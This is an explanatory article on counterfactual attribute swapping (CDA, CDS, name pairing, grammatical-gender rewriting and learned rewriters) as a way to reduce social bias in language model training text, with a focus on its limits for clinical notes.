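# Counterfactual attribute swapping: removing bias from training text, and its limits in clinical language

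## What is counterfactual attribute swapping, and what bias is it meant to remove?

Counterfactual attribute swapping edits a language model's training text to keep the model from associating neutral words with one social group. For example, the sentence "The doctor ran because he is late" gets a swapped copy, "The doctor ran because she is late." In a model's training text, this pair shows "doctor" once with each pronoun, so the two sentences together don't link doctors to men. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) used the pair in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* to illustrate bias in existing software. They then built a training method on the same kind of edit and called it counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). The copy is "counterfactual" because it gives the sentence as it would read if the doctor had been a woman.

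The edit swaps a sensitive attribute, which is a trait such as gender, race or religion that should not affect a system's output without good reason. Much of the published work deals with gender and treats it as binary.

### Where the association comes from

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Training adjusts the program to reduce its prediction errors. If "he" appears near "doctor" more often than "she" does, the model can lower its average error by favouring "he", whatever the doctor's gender in a particular sentence. It can therefore learn the stereotype without anyone programming it in. Lu and colleagues found that the gender bias of their models grew as training reduced the error.

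The skew in real training text is large. For *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied Dolma, the public corpus of about three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) used to train the open model OLMo 7B. They searched it for 220 occupations and counted the gendered terms that shared a sentence with each. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. When the team had OLMo 7B write about the same occupations, women appeared even less often than in the corpus, so the model had amplified the imbalance.

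Developers now put a model through several more rounds of training after it has learned from raw text, and these rounds can also change its gender bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed OLMo 3 through these rounds, prompting it for short life stories of workers without specifying their gender. Each round made a female character more likely, until the odds were 3.14 times those of the raw model, but occupational stereotypes persisted. Gadhia and colleagues also checked the text used in the first of these rounds and found only 7.7% more female than male words, too small a surplus to explain the shift. Word counts in the training text therefore account for much of a raw model's gender bias but not all of a finished model's, and a method that balances those counts has the same limit.

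Models can also infer a person's gender from something the person merely walks past. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) asked eight small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the likely gender of a person described only as walking past a place such as a cosmetics store. Passing something stereotypically female raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%.

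In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) distinguish allocation bias, where a system distributes something of value unfairly, from representation bias, where it distorts how a group is portrayed. A résumé filter that prefers men when applicants differ only in gender shows allocation bias. For representation bias, they cite a machine translation from 2017. "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." was translated into Hungarian, whose pronouns do not mark gender, and came back into English as "She is a nurse. He is a doctor."

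In health and social care, the second kind of distortion can turn into the first. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of 617 care records from a London local authority and had models summarise them. Google's Gemma, released in 2024, focused more on health problems in the male versions and more often played down the women's needs. Meta's Llama 3, also released in 2024, showed no such difference. Local authorities allocate care according to need, so a summary that understates a woman's needs could deprive her of services, although Rickman measured only the summaries, not any decisions based on them.

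### The definition of CDA and its assumption about labels

Training data for a task consists of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a text and $y$ is its label, the correct answer attached to it. Call the whole set $D$, and let $c$ be a swap: an edit that exchanges the words marking one group for those marking another and leaves the rest alone. Lu and colleagues define CDA as training on

$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

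which is the original data together with a swapped copy of every text. Each original and its copy form a matched pair, two texts that differ only in the sensitive attribute. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, call this the two-sided form, because some researchers train on the swapped copies alone.

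CDA changes the text but keeps the label $y$, so it assumes that the old answer is still correct for the new text. This is true in the doctor example, where the task is coreference resolution (working out which words refer to the same person), because "she" refers to the doctor just as "he" did. But CDA copies the label in every case without checking it, so when the assumption is false, the model trains on a wrong answer as if it were right.

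Failures of attribute swapping are easy to find even outside medicine. Garg, Perot and colleagues studied software that flags abusive comments in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018). Their baseline model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, though neither sentence is toxic. But "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should get different labels, since only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that forcing equal answers on them can hurt the more vulnerable group. Medicine also has asymmetric pairs, wherever a diagnosis depends on the patient's body.

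The assumption takes a different form for a language model that only learns to predict words, because there are no separate labels. The model learns to imitate the text itself, so the swapped sentence has to be worth imitating. Sun and colleagues give the standard counterexample, in which "she gave birth" becomes "he gave birth".

### Counting the doctors

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences about doctors, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". A model that guesses "he" after "doctor" will be right four times in five. Swapping the pronoun in every sentence produces 80 new sentences with "she" and 20 with "he". Combined with the originals, that makes 100 sentences with each pronoun.

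| Training text | "he" | "she" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| CDA: original plus swapped copy | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| CDS: each document swapped with probability ½ (average) | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The starting proportions do not matter, because $m$ sentences with "he" and $f$ with "she" become $m + f$ of each. The pronoun also no longer helps predict the job. If the same corpus also has 100 sentences about nurses, 10 with "he" and 90 with "she", then 80 of the 90 sentences with "he" are about a doctor before the swap, and 100 of 200 are afterwards.

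The last row of the table is counterfactual data substitution (CDS). Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *It's All in the Name* because doubling a corpus makes its word counts unlike those of natural language. Almost every word occurs an even number of times, and no word occurs exactly once. They could not say precisely how this would harm a model, but wanted to avoid the risk. CDS therefore replaces each document with its swapped version with probability 0.5, instead of adding the swapped version to the corpus. On average, 40 of the 80 sentences with "he" keep it and 10 of the 20 with "she" change to "he", which gives 50 of each.

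That balance holds on average, but not in every run. If each of the 100 sentences came from a different document, the number with "he" would have a standard deviation of 5, so a split of 45 to 55 would not be unusual. The spread is wider when many of the sentences share a document, because Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap whole documents at once to keep each one coherent. This unevenness hardly matters for common words in a large corpus, but it might for a rare disease mentioned in a dozen notes.

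### Changing the person and changing the words

The swap borrows its name from a more ambitious idea. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose that a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the system's prediction about a person who in fact belongs to group $a$ and whose other observed features are $x$. A subscript on $\hat{Y}$ names the group to which one supposes the person to belong. The requirement is

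$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other group $a'$. To evaluate the right-hand side, one first infers the person's background factors, those that the attribute does not cause, from what is known about them, then sets the attribute to its other value, and then works out what else would have changed as a result. Anything that the attribute causes changes with it.

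Garg and colleagues ask for less. Their counterfactual token fairness takes a list of identity words, substitutes one for another in the text, and requires the model's score $f$ to stay within a small margin:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

for every substituted version $x'$ of every text $x$. Nothing changes except the words on the list. They describe this as more limited than the general notion. It is also far easier to carry out, since it needs no theory of what race or gender causes, and it steps around the dispute over whether "the same person, but of another race" means anything definite.

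An example from Kusner and colleagues shows that a model can meet either requirement and fail the other. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars; members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. If the insurer's model reads a written description of each driver and sets the price by the car's colour alone, swapping the word for the driver's race doesn't change the price, so the model passes the token test. It fails counterfactual fairness, because a driver from that group would have been less likely to own a red car, and so to pay more, if born into another group. Kusner and colleagues show that a linear formula using both race and colour can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race, leaving only aggressiveness, which makes the model counterfactually fair. But swapping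 the race word while leaving the car red then changes the price, so this model fails the token test.

So a system can pass either test and fail the other. Studies of swapped text often treat the two tests as one. Rickman quotes Kusner and colleagues' definition, then applies it to edited records, in which "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman with reduced mobility" becomes the same sentence about Mr Smith. That edit is useful for testing whether a model treats a note differently when the words for gender change. It does not show what would have happened to Mrs Smith had she been a man. She might have had other illnesses, or described them differently to her social worker, and the note would then have been different.

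### Measuring the bias

Research on swapping uses several recurring measures, which do not always rise and fall together. Many of the clinical experiments concern phenotyping, which means deciding from a patient's notes whether the patient has a given condition. Doctors, nurses and other caregivers write these notes to describe a patient's state and progress and to record their own impressions. The roughly 1.85 million intensive-care notes used in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* averaged 271 words.

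A phenotyping system's true positive rate is the share of patients with the condition whom it correctly identifies, $P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1)$. Its false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it wrongly flags, $P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 0)$. Computing these rates separately for women and men shows which group the system more often misses or wrongly flags. If a model finds 40 of 50 depressed women and 30 of 50 depressed men, the true positive rates are 80% and 60%, and the model misses depressed men twice as often as depressed women. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls equality of both rates across groups "equalized odds".

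The flip rate is the share of matched pairs on which the model gives two different answers; some papers call it the mismatch ratio. *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction* (2022) paired each of 312 hospital notes with a copy in which the pronouns were swapped. The model was expected to give the same answer about depression for both versions. A model that always gives the same answer for both members of a pair is called invariant, and its flip rate is zero.

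Invariance does not measure accuracy. A model that answers "no depression" to every note has a perfect flip rate but misses every patient who has depression. Garg and colleagues also make the converse point, that a classifier can have equal error rates across groups on real texts and still go wrong on swapped versions that don't appear in its data.

The flip rate also doesn't show which way a model's answers change. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models judge the urgency of emergency patients in 9,346 matched pairs, and found flip rates from 9.9% to 43.8%. The model with the highest rate, Nemotron-3-Super, erred almost equally against women and men. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent about twice as often as it did the male version. Yet DeepSeek's ratings were almost equally well calibrated for the two sexes, meaning that women and men given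 the same rating were admitted to hospital at nearly the same rate.

Flip rates and error rates are extrinsic measures, which means they measure how a model performs on a task. Intrinsic measures examine the word associations inside the model. One common test, StereoSet, counts how often a model rates a stereotyped association as more likely than its opposite, so 50% means no overall tendency toward either. Others measure distances between word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Intrinsic measures are easy to run and need no patients, and researchers long assumed that a better intrinsic score meant fairer behaviour. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested that assumption for a standard embedding measure, found no reliable relationship, and advised engineers to test the application itself. An improvement in a model's word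 associations after a swap therefore doesn't show that the swap helps anyone.

### Gender words and biological sex

Gender words, such as "she", "Mr" and "grandmother", mark someone as male or female. Biological sex refers to the patient's anatomy, hormones and chromosomes. The two usually agree in a clinical note, but not always. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* describes notes in which the clinician identifies the patient as a transgender woman and then writes "he". A swap changes only the gender words. Even if it turns "she" into "he" throughout a record, the organs, hormone levels and past operations described there are still those of the original patient.

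## How is a swapped training text made?

A training corpus holds millions of sentences, too many to swap by hand, so a program has to find the words that mark gender and choose a replacement for each. Several published methods incorrectly swap this sentence from a collection of professional biographies: "Laura discovered her passion for programming after teaching herself some Python." A correct swap changes the name and the two pronouns and keeps the other eight words.

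### Word lists and grammar rules

The original CDA program by Lu and colleagues uses a list of 124 pairs of gendered words. As Hall Maudslay and colleagues describe it, the simplest version replaces every listed word with its partner, so "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen". The program swaps words in both directions, so "her husband" becomes "his wife". If it only replaced masculine words with feminine ones, the result would be "her wife".

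English pronouns don't pair off so neatly.

| Role in the sentence | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("___ left") | she | he |
| Object ("we saw ___") | her | him |
| Before a noun ("___ schedule") | her | his |
| Standing alone ("it is ___") | hers | his |

"Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", and "his" to "her" or "hers". Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, show that no fixed choice works for "unfortunately for her, I recently changed her schedule". Always replacing "her" with "him" produces "changed him schedule", and always replacing it with "his" produces "unfortunately for his". To choose the right form, Lu and colleagues added a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word with its grammatical role. In "her teacher was proud of her", the tagger marks the first "her" as a possessive and the second as a personal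 pronoun, so the swap gives "his teacher was proud of him".

A tagger can't distinguish two senses of a word when both are nouns. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, ran a widely used word-list program on the biography of a woman called Memory who had a "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy". The program changed this to "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". It also failed to recognize "Memory" as a name.

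Hall Maudslay and colleagues object to listing "manager" and "manageress" as a pair, because swapping them treats "manager" as a word for men, although it has become neutral. They also point out that "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no natural partner, so a list of pairs cannot cover them.

Such errors may be uncommon. For *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) used a word list to make training text for small language models. They checked a sample of the output by hand and judged 96% of the sample correct. At that rate, a million swapped passages would still include about 40,000 faulty ones.

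Lu and colleagues tested their swaps on coreference systems and simple language models. They put occupations into template sentences, such as "The doctor cried because he was sad", and compared how strongly a coreference system linked each occupation to "he" and to "she". For the language models, they compared the probability of each occupation after "He is a" and "She is a". CDA reduced the difference in both tasks while preserving accuracy. It also beat an older method that removes gender from word embeddings, by a wide margin when the model learned its embeddings during training. The two methods worked well together when the embeddings were pre-trained.

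### Sentences about named people

A word list without names creates mismatches, such as turning "Elizabeth ... she ... queen" into "Elizabeth ... he ... king". To prevent this, Lu and colleagues' improved program uses coreference resolution to find gendered words that refer to a named person, and leaves them unchanged. In the sentence about Laura, "her" and "herself" both refer to a named woman, so the swapped copy is identical to the original.

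Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that this veto can strengthen the bias that CDA is meant to remove. In their example, "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive", the program leaves "he" unchanged because the pronoun refers to Tom, but CDA still adds the copy to the corpus. The model is then trained on "he" with "executive" twice and never on the version with "she".

The doubling alone doesn't change any proportions, since the rest of the corpus doubles too. The overall balance can still get worse, depending on the sentences without names. Suppose 100 sentences describe executives, 70 with "he" and 30 with "she". Seventy of the 100 name the executive (60 men and 10 women), and the other 30 do not (10 men and 20 women). CDA with the veto duplicates the named sentences unchanged, which gives 120 with "he" and 20 with "she", and balances the unnamed ones at 30 each. "He" now appears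 in 150 of 200 sentences, or 75%, up from 70%. If the unnamed sentences had also leaned towards men, CDA would still have reduced the imbalance, but by less than without the veto.

CDS avoids the duplication by replacing text instead of adding copies. But the veto still leaves every sentence about a named person as biased as before.

### Pairing the names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues solve this by swapping the names as well. If "Tom" becomes a woman's name whenever "he" becomes "she", the sentence stays coherent and the program needs neither the veto nor coreference resolution. In 2018, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had instead replaced names with placeholders, but Tokpo and Calders point out that real text still contains names, so a model can pick up gender from them.

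Each name needs a fixed partner. Hall Maudslay and colleagues matched names by both popularity and how strongly they indicate one sex, using United States Social Security records, which show how many boys and girls have received each first name since 1880. Matching by popularity alone might have paired "John" with "Taylor", which both sexes use, and the swap would often have failed to change the apparent gender. Matching only by how strongly a name indicates one sex might have paired the very common "James" with the rare "Sybil". "Sybil" would then have appeared almost entirely in text originally about men, and a model could have learned to treat it as another man's name.

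They therefore matched on both properties at once. Let $p_i$ be the number of people with name $i$ who belong to the sex that uses it more, and $s_i$ the number who belong to the other sex. Each name is then a point $(p_i, s_i)$, and the task is to assign every man's name $i$ to a different woman's name $\pi(i)$ so that the total distance is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{2500} \sqrt{(p_i - p_{\pi(i)})^2 + (s_i - s_{\pi(i)})^2}$$

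Suppose two invented men's names are at (90, 1) and (50, 20), in thousands, and two women's names are at (80, 2) and (45, 25). Pairing them in order gives a total distance of about 17, while the opposite pairing gives about 86. The shorter total matches the common, clearly gendered names with each other, and the rarer, more ambiguous names with each other. With 2,500 names of each sex, there are too many possible assignments to compare, but the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, finds the best one efficiently. A separate program uses context to identify which words are names, because "Rose", "Amber" and "Mark" are also ordinary words.

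With these pairs, the program changes "Laura" to "Anthony". But when Tokpo and Calders ran it on the sentence about Laura, it produced "Anthony discovered his passion for programming after teaching herself some Python", because the word list lacked "himself" and "herself".

#### How well the paired names worked

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word embeddings on news articles and Wikipedia, with and without each kind of swap. They used both counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and counterfactual data substitution (CDS).

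They first looked for indirect bias, an association between words that aren't themselves gendered. "Football" and "business", for example, may end up close together because both often appear near words for men. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the untreated embeddings, half male and half female, and used an algorithm to cluster them by position. Then they measured cluster purity, or how closely the clusters matched the original male and female halves. CDS with paired names reduced purity by 58% on the news text, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609, an average of 49%. These figures imply a purity close to 1 before treatment, an almost perfect split by gender.

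Swaps that left names unchanged did significantly worse. Adding the same names to the older method of removing gender from embeddings reduced purity by only 11% on the news text and 1% on Wikipedia, so the longer word list can't fully explain the difference.

But some of the association remained after CDS with paired names. A classifier trained to recover the former gender of biased words from the Wikipedia embeddings was still right 88.9% of the time.

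They also tested direct bias, such as whether maths words lie closer to male words and arts words closer to female ones. The results below are effect sizes, where 0 means no difference and a negative number means the stereotype has reversed.

| Treatment of the text | News, arts vs maths | News, arts vs science | Wikipedia, arts vs maths | Wikipedia, arts vs science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
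| CDA, word list only | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| CDA with the veto | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| CDA with paired names | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| CDS with paired names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

On the news text, the veto undid most of the benefit of the plain word list, which fits the argument about Tom. Pairing names reduced the bias until the test could no longer distinguish it from zero. But on Wikipedia, every kind of swap left a significant bias, and three slightly increased the association between gender and science. On a third test, which compared career words with family words, CDS with paired names only lowered the score from 1.74 to 1.45 on the news text.

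Removing gender from the embeddings themselves generally did slightly better on these direct tests, but it also removed gender from words whose meaning includes it. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", the best version of that method had an error rate of 27.1% on the news text, compared with 9.3% for the untreated embeddings. Swapped text made these analogies more accurate than no treatment did.

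### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing a noun's gender means changing other words too. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" means "the German engineer is very skilled". Replacing only "ingeniero" with "ingeniera" leaves the article and both adjectives in the masculine. The correct version, "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", changes four of the six words. The rules also vary by language. Hebrew verbs, for example, change with gender, unlike the Spanish "es".

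One part of the sentence about Laura is easier to swap in Spanish than in English, because "su pasión" can mean "her passion" or "his passion". But if the text calls her "la ingeniera experta" instead of using her name, the article, noun and adjective all have to change.

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that makes a swapped sentence in four steps. The program analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person, works out which other words must change, and produces their new forms.

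The third step is the difficult one. The program represents the sentence as a tree, in which each word $i$ has a link to the word $h(i)$ on which it depends. Every word also has a grammatical tag $m_i$, such as "masculine singular". For a sentence of $n$ words, the probability of a whole set of tags is

$$P(m_1, \ldots, m_n) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \psi(m_i, m_{h(i)})\,\phi_i(m_i)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor $\psi$ is high when the tags of two linked words agree as they usually do in that language, given the words' parts of speech and the type of link. The program learns it from sentences that linguists have analysed. The factor $\phi_i$ discourages unnecessary changes: it equals a number $\alpha > 1$ if word $i$ keeps its old tag, and 1 if it doesn't.

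Consider "el" after "ingeniero" has become feminine. Keeping "el" masculine earns the bonus $\alpha$ but a low agreement score, while changing it to "la" earns a high agreement score and no bonus. The article changes if

$$\psi(\text{fem}, \text{fem}) > \alpha\,\psi(\text{masc}, \text{fem})$$

Zmigrod and colleagues set $\log \alpha = 1$, so the agreement score with the change has to be more than about 2.7 times as high as the score without it. The word "es" has no gender to correct, so it stays as it is.

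Native speakers swapped 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand to provide the correct answers. The program produced the right form for 90% of the words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the noun that the experimenters had changed themselves. These figures overstate how well it swaps gender, because most words in a sentence don't need to change. In Spanish, about 93% of the gender changes it made were right, but it made only 74% of the changes that were needed. In Hebrew, the figures were 87% and 62%. Simple handwritten agreement rules made even fewer of the needed changes, 51% in Spanish and 40% in Hebrew.

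Many of the missed changes involve two nouns for the same person. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer"), the program may make "ingeniero" feminine but leave "escritor" masculine, because joined nouns don't normally have to agree in gender. The program has no information about which nouns refer to the same person. Adding that information would create loops in the tree, and the program could no longer calculate the probabilities exactly. Some words are also ambiguous, such as "alemán", which can mean a German man or the German language.

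The team then trained language models on Wikipedia text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. They measured stereotyping by comparing the probabilities of phrases such as "el ingeniero bueno" and "la ingeniera buena", the masculine and feminine forms of "the good engineer". The four-step swap reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

For the engineer, the gap between the two log probabilities fell from 3.7 to 2.0. Swapping only the noun left the gap at about 3.8 and damaged the model's grammar. The model then gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "el ingeniero bueno".

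### A rewriter trained on human examples

Instead of writing more rules, researchers can train a language model to rewrite the text. This requires examples of correct rewriting, and no large collection existed until 2022. Qian and colleagues paid 524 crowdworkers to create one over five months. One worker marked the words in a passage that revealed gender, race or age, a second labelled the group each word indicated, and a third rewrote the passage for a different group. The resulting dataset, PANDA, contains 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages. Gender accounts for 70% of them, and race and age for just under 15% each.

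Qian and colleagues used these pairs to train BART, a language model that turns one text into another, and called the result the perturber. The perturber takes a passage, a word from that passage and a target group. For the example sentence, the input would be the sentence itself, "Laura" and "man". A correct output would give Laura a man's name and change "her" and "herself" to match. More than one name can be correct. When workers rewrote "Queen Victoria" as a man, both "King Victor" and "King Jacob" were acceptable.

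This design avoids the pronoun errors that word lists make. Given "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her", a rule-based tool called AugLy produced "kiss him friends cheek", and another called TextFlint changed nothing. The perturber produced "He bent over to kiss his friends cheek before sliding in next to her." On a test set of human rewrites, its output differed from the human version by 5.2 words on average, compared with 7.9 for AugLy and 9.3 for TextFlint.

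In that sentence the perturber changed one person's gender and left the friend a woman, whereas a word list changes everyone at once. This difference can affect the label. Qian and colleagues give an example from a task in which a system must determine whether one sentence follows from another. "John saw his uncle" doesn't follow from "John saw his aunt". If the perturber turns the aunt into an uncle, the two sentences become identical and the correct answer changes. A two-way word list would swap "aunt" and "uncle", preserving the contrast.

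Such cases seem rare in ordinary text. An expert checked 125 rewritten examples from five standard tasks and agreed with the original label for 116 of them. Qian and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to errors in the source data.

The human examples have flaws of their own, which a model can learn. Four experts audited 300 of the pairs and reported even minor problems:

| Problem in the human rewrite | Share of pairs |
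|---|---|
| Changes a fact about the world | 44.7% |
| Incomplete or incorrect change | 25.7% |
| First worker marked an unsuitable word | 18.7% |
| Typing errors or unnatural wording | 18.0% |
| No change where one was needed | 3.7% |

The factual changes mostly result from the method, since any rewrite of Queen Victoria as a man describes a king who never existed. The incomplete rewrites are more worrying. In one long biography, a worker changed the first pronoun but missed the rest, producing "In her second year he neglected his medical studies".

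Workers also left body parts unchanged when they changed a person's gender, and the perturber does the same. Qian and colleagues kept these examples to include transgender people. They say such cases are rare in their data, but references to bodies are far more common in patient notes.

### Rewriters trained on corrected swaps

To train a rewriter without thousands of hours of human work, Tokpo and Calders used other language models to repair the faulty output of a word-list program. In the Laura sentence, the word list produces "Anthony ... teaching herself". ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that don't fit their context, should flag "herself". The program blanks out the flagged word, and BART fills the gap, ideally with "himself". A classifier then discards any passage whose apparent gender hasn't changed. The remaining pairs of original and repaired text are used to train the rewriter,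 which is another copy of BART.

Training minimises the sum of two errors:

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X) \;-\; \log P(\bar{g} \mid \bar{z})$$

The first term is small when the rewriter, given the original text $X$, assigns a high probability to each word $y_t$ of the repaired version. The second is small when a separate network, the discriminator, estimates from a summary $\bar{z}$ of the rewriter's output that the text is about the opposite gender $\bar{g}$. This second term trains the rewriter to change the gender even where the training example is wrong. The discriminator's input is the rewriter's scores for every possible word rather than the chosen words, because the training signal can't pass through the all-or-nothing step of choosing a word.

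The rewriter corrected many of the errors caused by swapping words from a list. Where the word list produced the phrase "prides himself on her hands-on approach" about a woman, the rewriter wrote "herself". It also replaced names that weren't on the list.

The average gains were uneven. Tokpo and Calders measured perplexity, a rough guide to fluency that is low when another language model predicts the text well. On online comments, it fell from 109.5 with the word list to 92.8. On biographies, it barely changed, at 59.7 against 59.8. The share of texts whose gender had changed rose by less than one percentage point for both kinds of text.

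Unlike a word list, the rewriter can also alter words that have nothing to do with gender. One woman's biography mentioned a Bachelor of Science and a Bachelor of Nursing. The word list turned "Bachelor" into "Spinster" in both degrees, while the rewriter kept the first degree and changed the second to a Master of Nursing. A reader will notice "Spinster of Nursing" at once, but "Master of Nursing" reads well, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to see that the original doesn't mention that degree. The rewriter also changed "I couldn't read an article" to "I didn't even read an article".

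#### FairFlow

*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) removed the handmade word list as well. The user supplies a single pair, such as "she" and "he". A classifier learns to tell the two apart from their embeddings and then searches a corpus for other words that fall clearly on one side. To find each word's partner, a second network converts the word's embedding into a form where the first few numbers hold the gender and the others hold the rest of the meaning. The program replaces the gender numbers with the average for the other gender, converts the embedding back and finds the word that matches. The rest of the procedure resembles the 2023 version, but without a discriminator.

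The automatic list contains sensible pairs, such as "heir" and "heiress" or "husband" and "wife". It also pairs "human" with "female" and "Jesus" with "Mary". Tokpo and Calders added first-name pairs from Hall Maudslay and colleagues.

FairFlow's biographies had a perplexity of 39.9, compared with 43.5 for the word list's and 41.0 for the originals. Scoring lower than the originals isn't entirely good, since it suggests that FairFlow replaces some unusual wording with more predictable wording. On online comments, FairFlow changed the apparent gender less reliably than the word list did (71% against 79%).

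The two studies have conflicting results on how much the repair step matters. In 2023, a rewriter trained on unrepaired swaps, without a discriminator, changed the gender of only 51% of biographies. In 2024, a very similar rewriter changed 98.7%, although it copied the word list's mistakes. The repairs clearly improve the wording, but there is only weak evidence that a rewriter needs them in order to change the gender.

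Tokpo and Calders also compared several methods on a harder passage, about a beauty queen whose name appears as both "Christina" and "Kristina".

| Method | "Miss Earth" | "most beautiful girls" | "Christina" and "Kristina" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list with paired names | Miss Earth | most beautiful boys | Joe and Gilbert |
| BART trained on unrepaired swaps | Miss Earth | most beautiful boys | Joe and Alberto |
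| FairFlow | Mr Earth | most handsome boys | "he" and Irving |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Mister Hero | most handsome men | Christopher, both times |
| ChatGPT | Mr. Earth | most handsome guys | Christian, both times |

The word list turned one woman into two men because it looks up each spelling separately. The small Llama model kept the person consistent but invented a competition. ChatGPT did best here without any special training. However, Tokpo and Calders found that it sometimes skipped names, especially those of public figures. They preferred a small rewriter mainly because running ChatGPT over a large corpus cost too much.

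### Race, religion and age

Gender is the easiest attribute to swap, because English has many words that come in male and female pairs. Words for race don't pair up this way, and some have other meanings. "Black" and "white" are also colours, so a program that swaps them without regard to context will turn a white shirt into an "Asian shirt" or exchange the sides in a game of chess. Qian and colleagues note that some earlier tools left these two words out for this reason, and so couldn't handle those groups at all. Their perturber uses the context, so it can in principle tell when the words refer to people.

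An attribute can also have more than two groups. Qian and colleagues use six racial categories from the United States census, so a CDA corpus with every version of every text would be six times as long as the original. Substitution avoids this, but to give each of $k$ groups an equal share, a program must keep the original with probability $1/k$ and choose each of the other groups with the same probability. For two groups, this is the coin toss used in CDS.

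Qian and colleagues instead choose the new group at random from all the groups except the original. Suppose each passage mentions one person, and 80% of these people are white and 4% belong to each of the other five groups. After substitution, 4% will be white and 19.2% will belong to each of the other groups, which reverses the imbalance rather than removing it. The effect is weaker in passages that mention several people, because the program changes only one of them.

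Names are a poor guide to race. When workers were asked to make "Malcolm" African American, some changed the name and others left it because they thought Malcolm might already be Black. Some workers also treated nationality as race and marked "Australian" as a word to replace, although Australians belong to many races. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggested in 2019 that their method of pairing names might also reduce racial bias, but expected suitable pairs to be hard to find.

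The original word can also have a history that its replacement lacks. Some rewrites in PANDA turned "white-trash" into "black-trash", and "white supremacy" into "cherokee supremacy". Qian and colleagues removed 43 examples that either created a new slur or presented an oppressed group as the oppressor, and they warn that others probably remain.

Age often appears as a number, and changing it can make other details implausible. In one passage, the narrator is about to turn eleven and can "rival most boys my age". A worker asked to make the narrator a young adult changed the age to eighteen but kept the word "boys". The perturber changed the age to twenty and "boys" to "men", which fits the new age better.

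To swap religion, Tokpo and Calders gave FairFlow the pair "Catholic" and "Muslim". They showed the result for only one sentence, about a man who converted "from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism". In FairFlow's version he converted to Sunni Islam, in ChatGPT's to Islam, and in Llama 3's from Islam to Islam. The word-list program had no entry for religion and produced nothing. Tokpo and Calders measured FairFlow's performance only for gender, because they found few resources for testing swaps of attributes such as race.

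## Does training on swapped text reduce bias?

Training on swapped text makes a model treat the words "he" and "she" more alike, with a large effect on some tests, but it is harder to show that the model then treats men and women more alike. The best early evidence comes from coreference resolution.

### Coreference and the WinoBias test

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, created WinoBias, a set of 3,160 test sentences about people in 40 occupations. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and then uses a pronoun for one of them, as in "The doctor hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed." The same sentence also appears with "she". The researchers used United States labour statistics to classify which version was stereotyped. The pronoun's gender never helps identify the person it refers to, so an unbiased system should do equally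 well on both versions.

The sentence about the doctor is type 1, which a system can resolve only by knowing something about the world, such as why people hire secretaries. It can resolve type 2 sentences from their grammar. For example, in "The mechanic phoned the nurse and thanked her", "her" can't refer to the mechanic.

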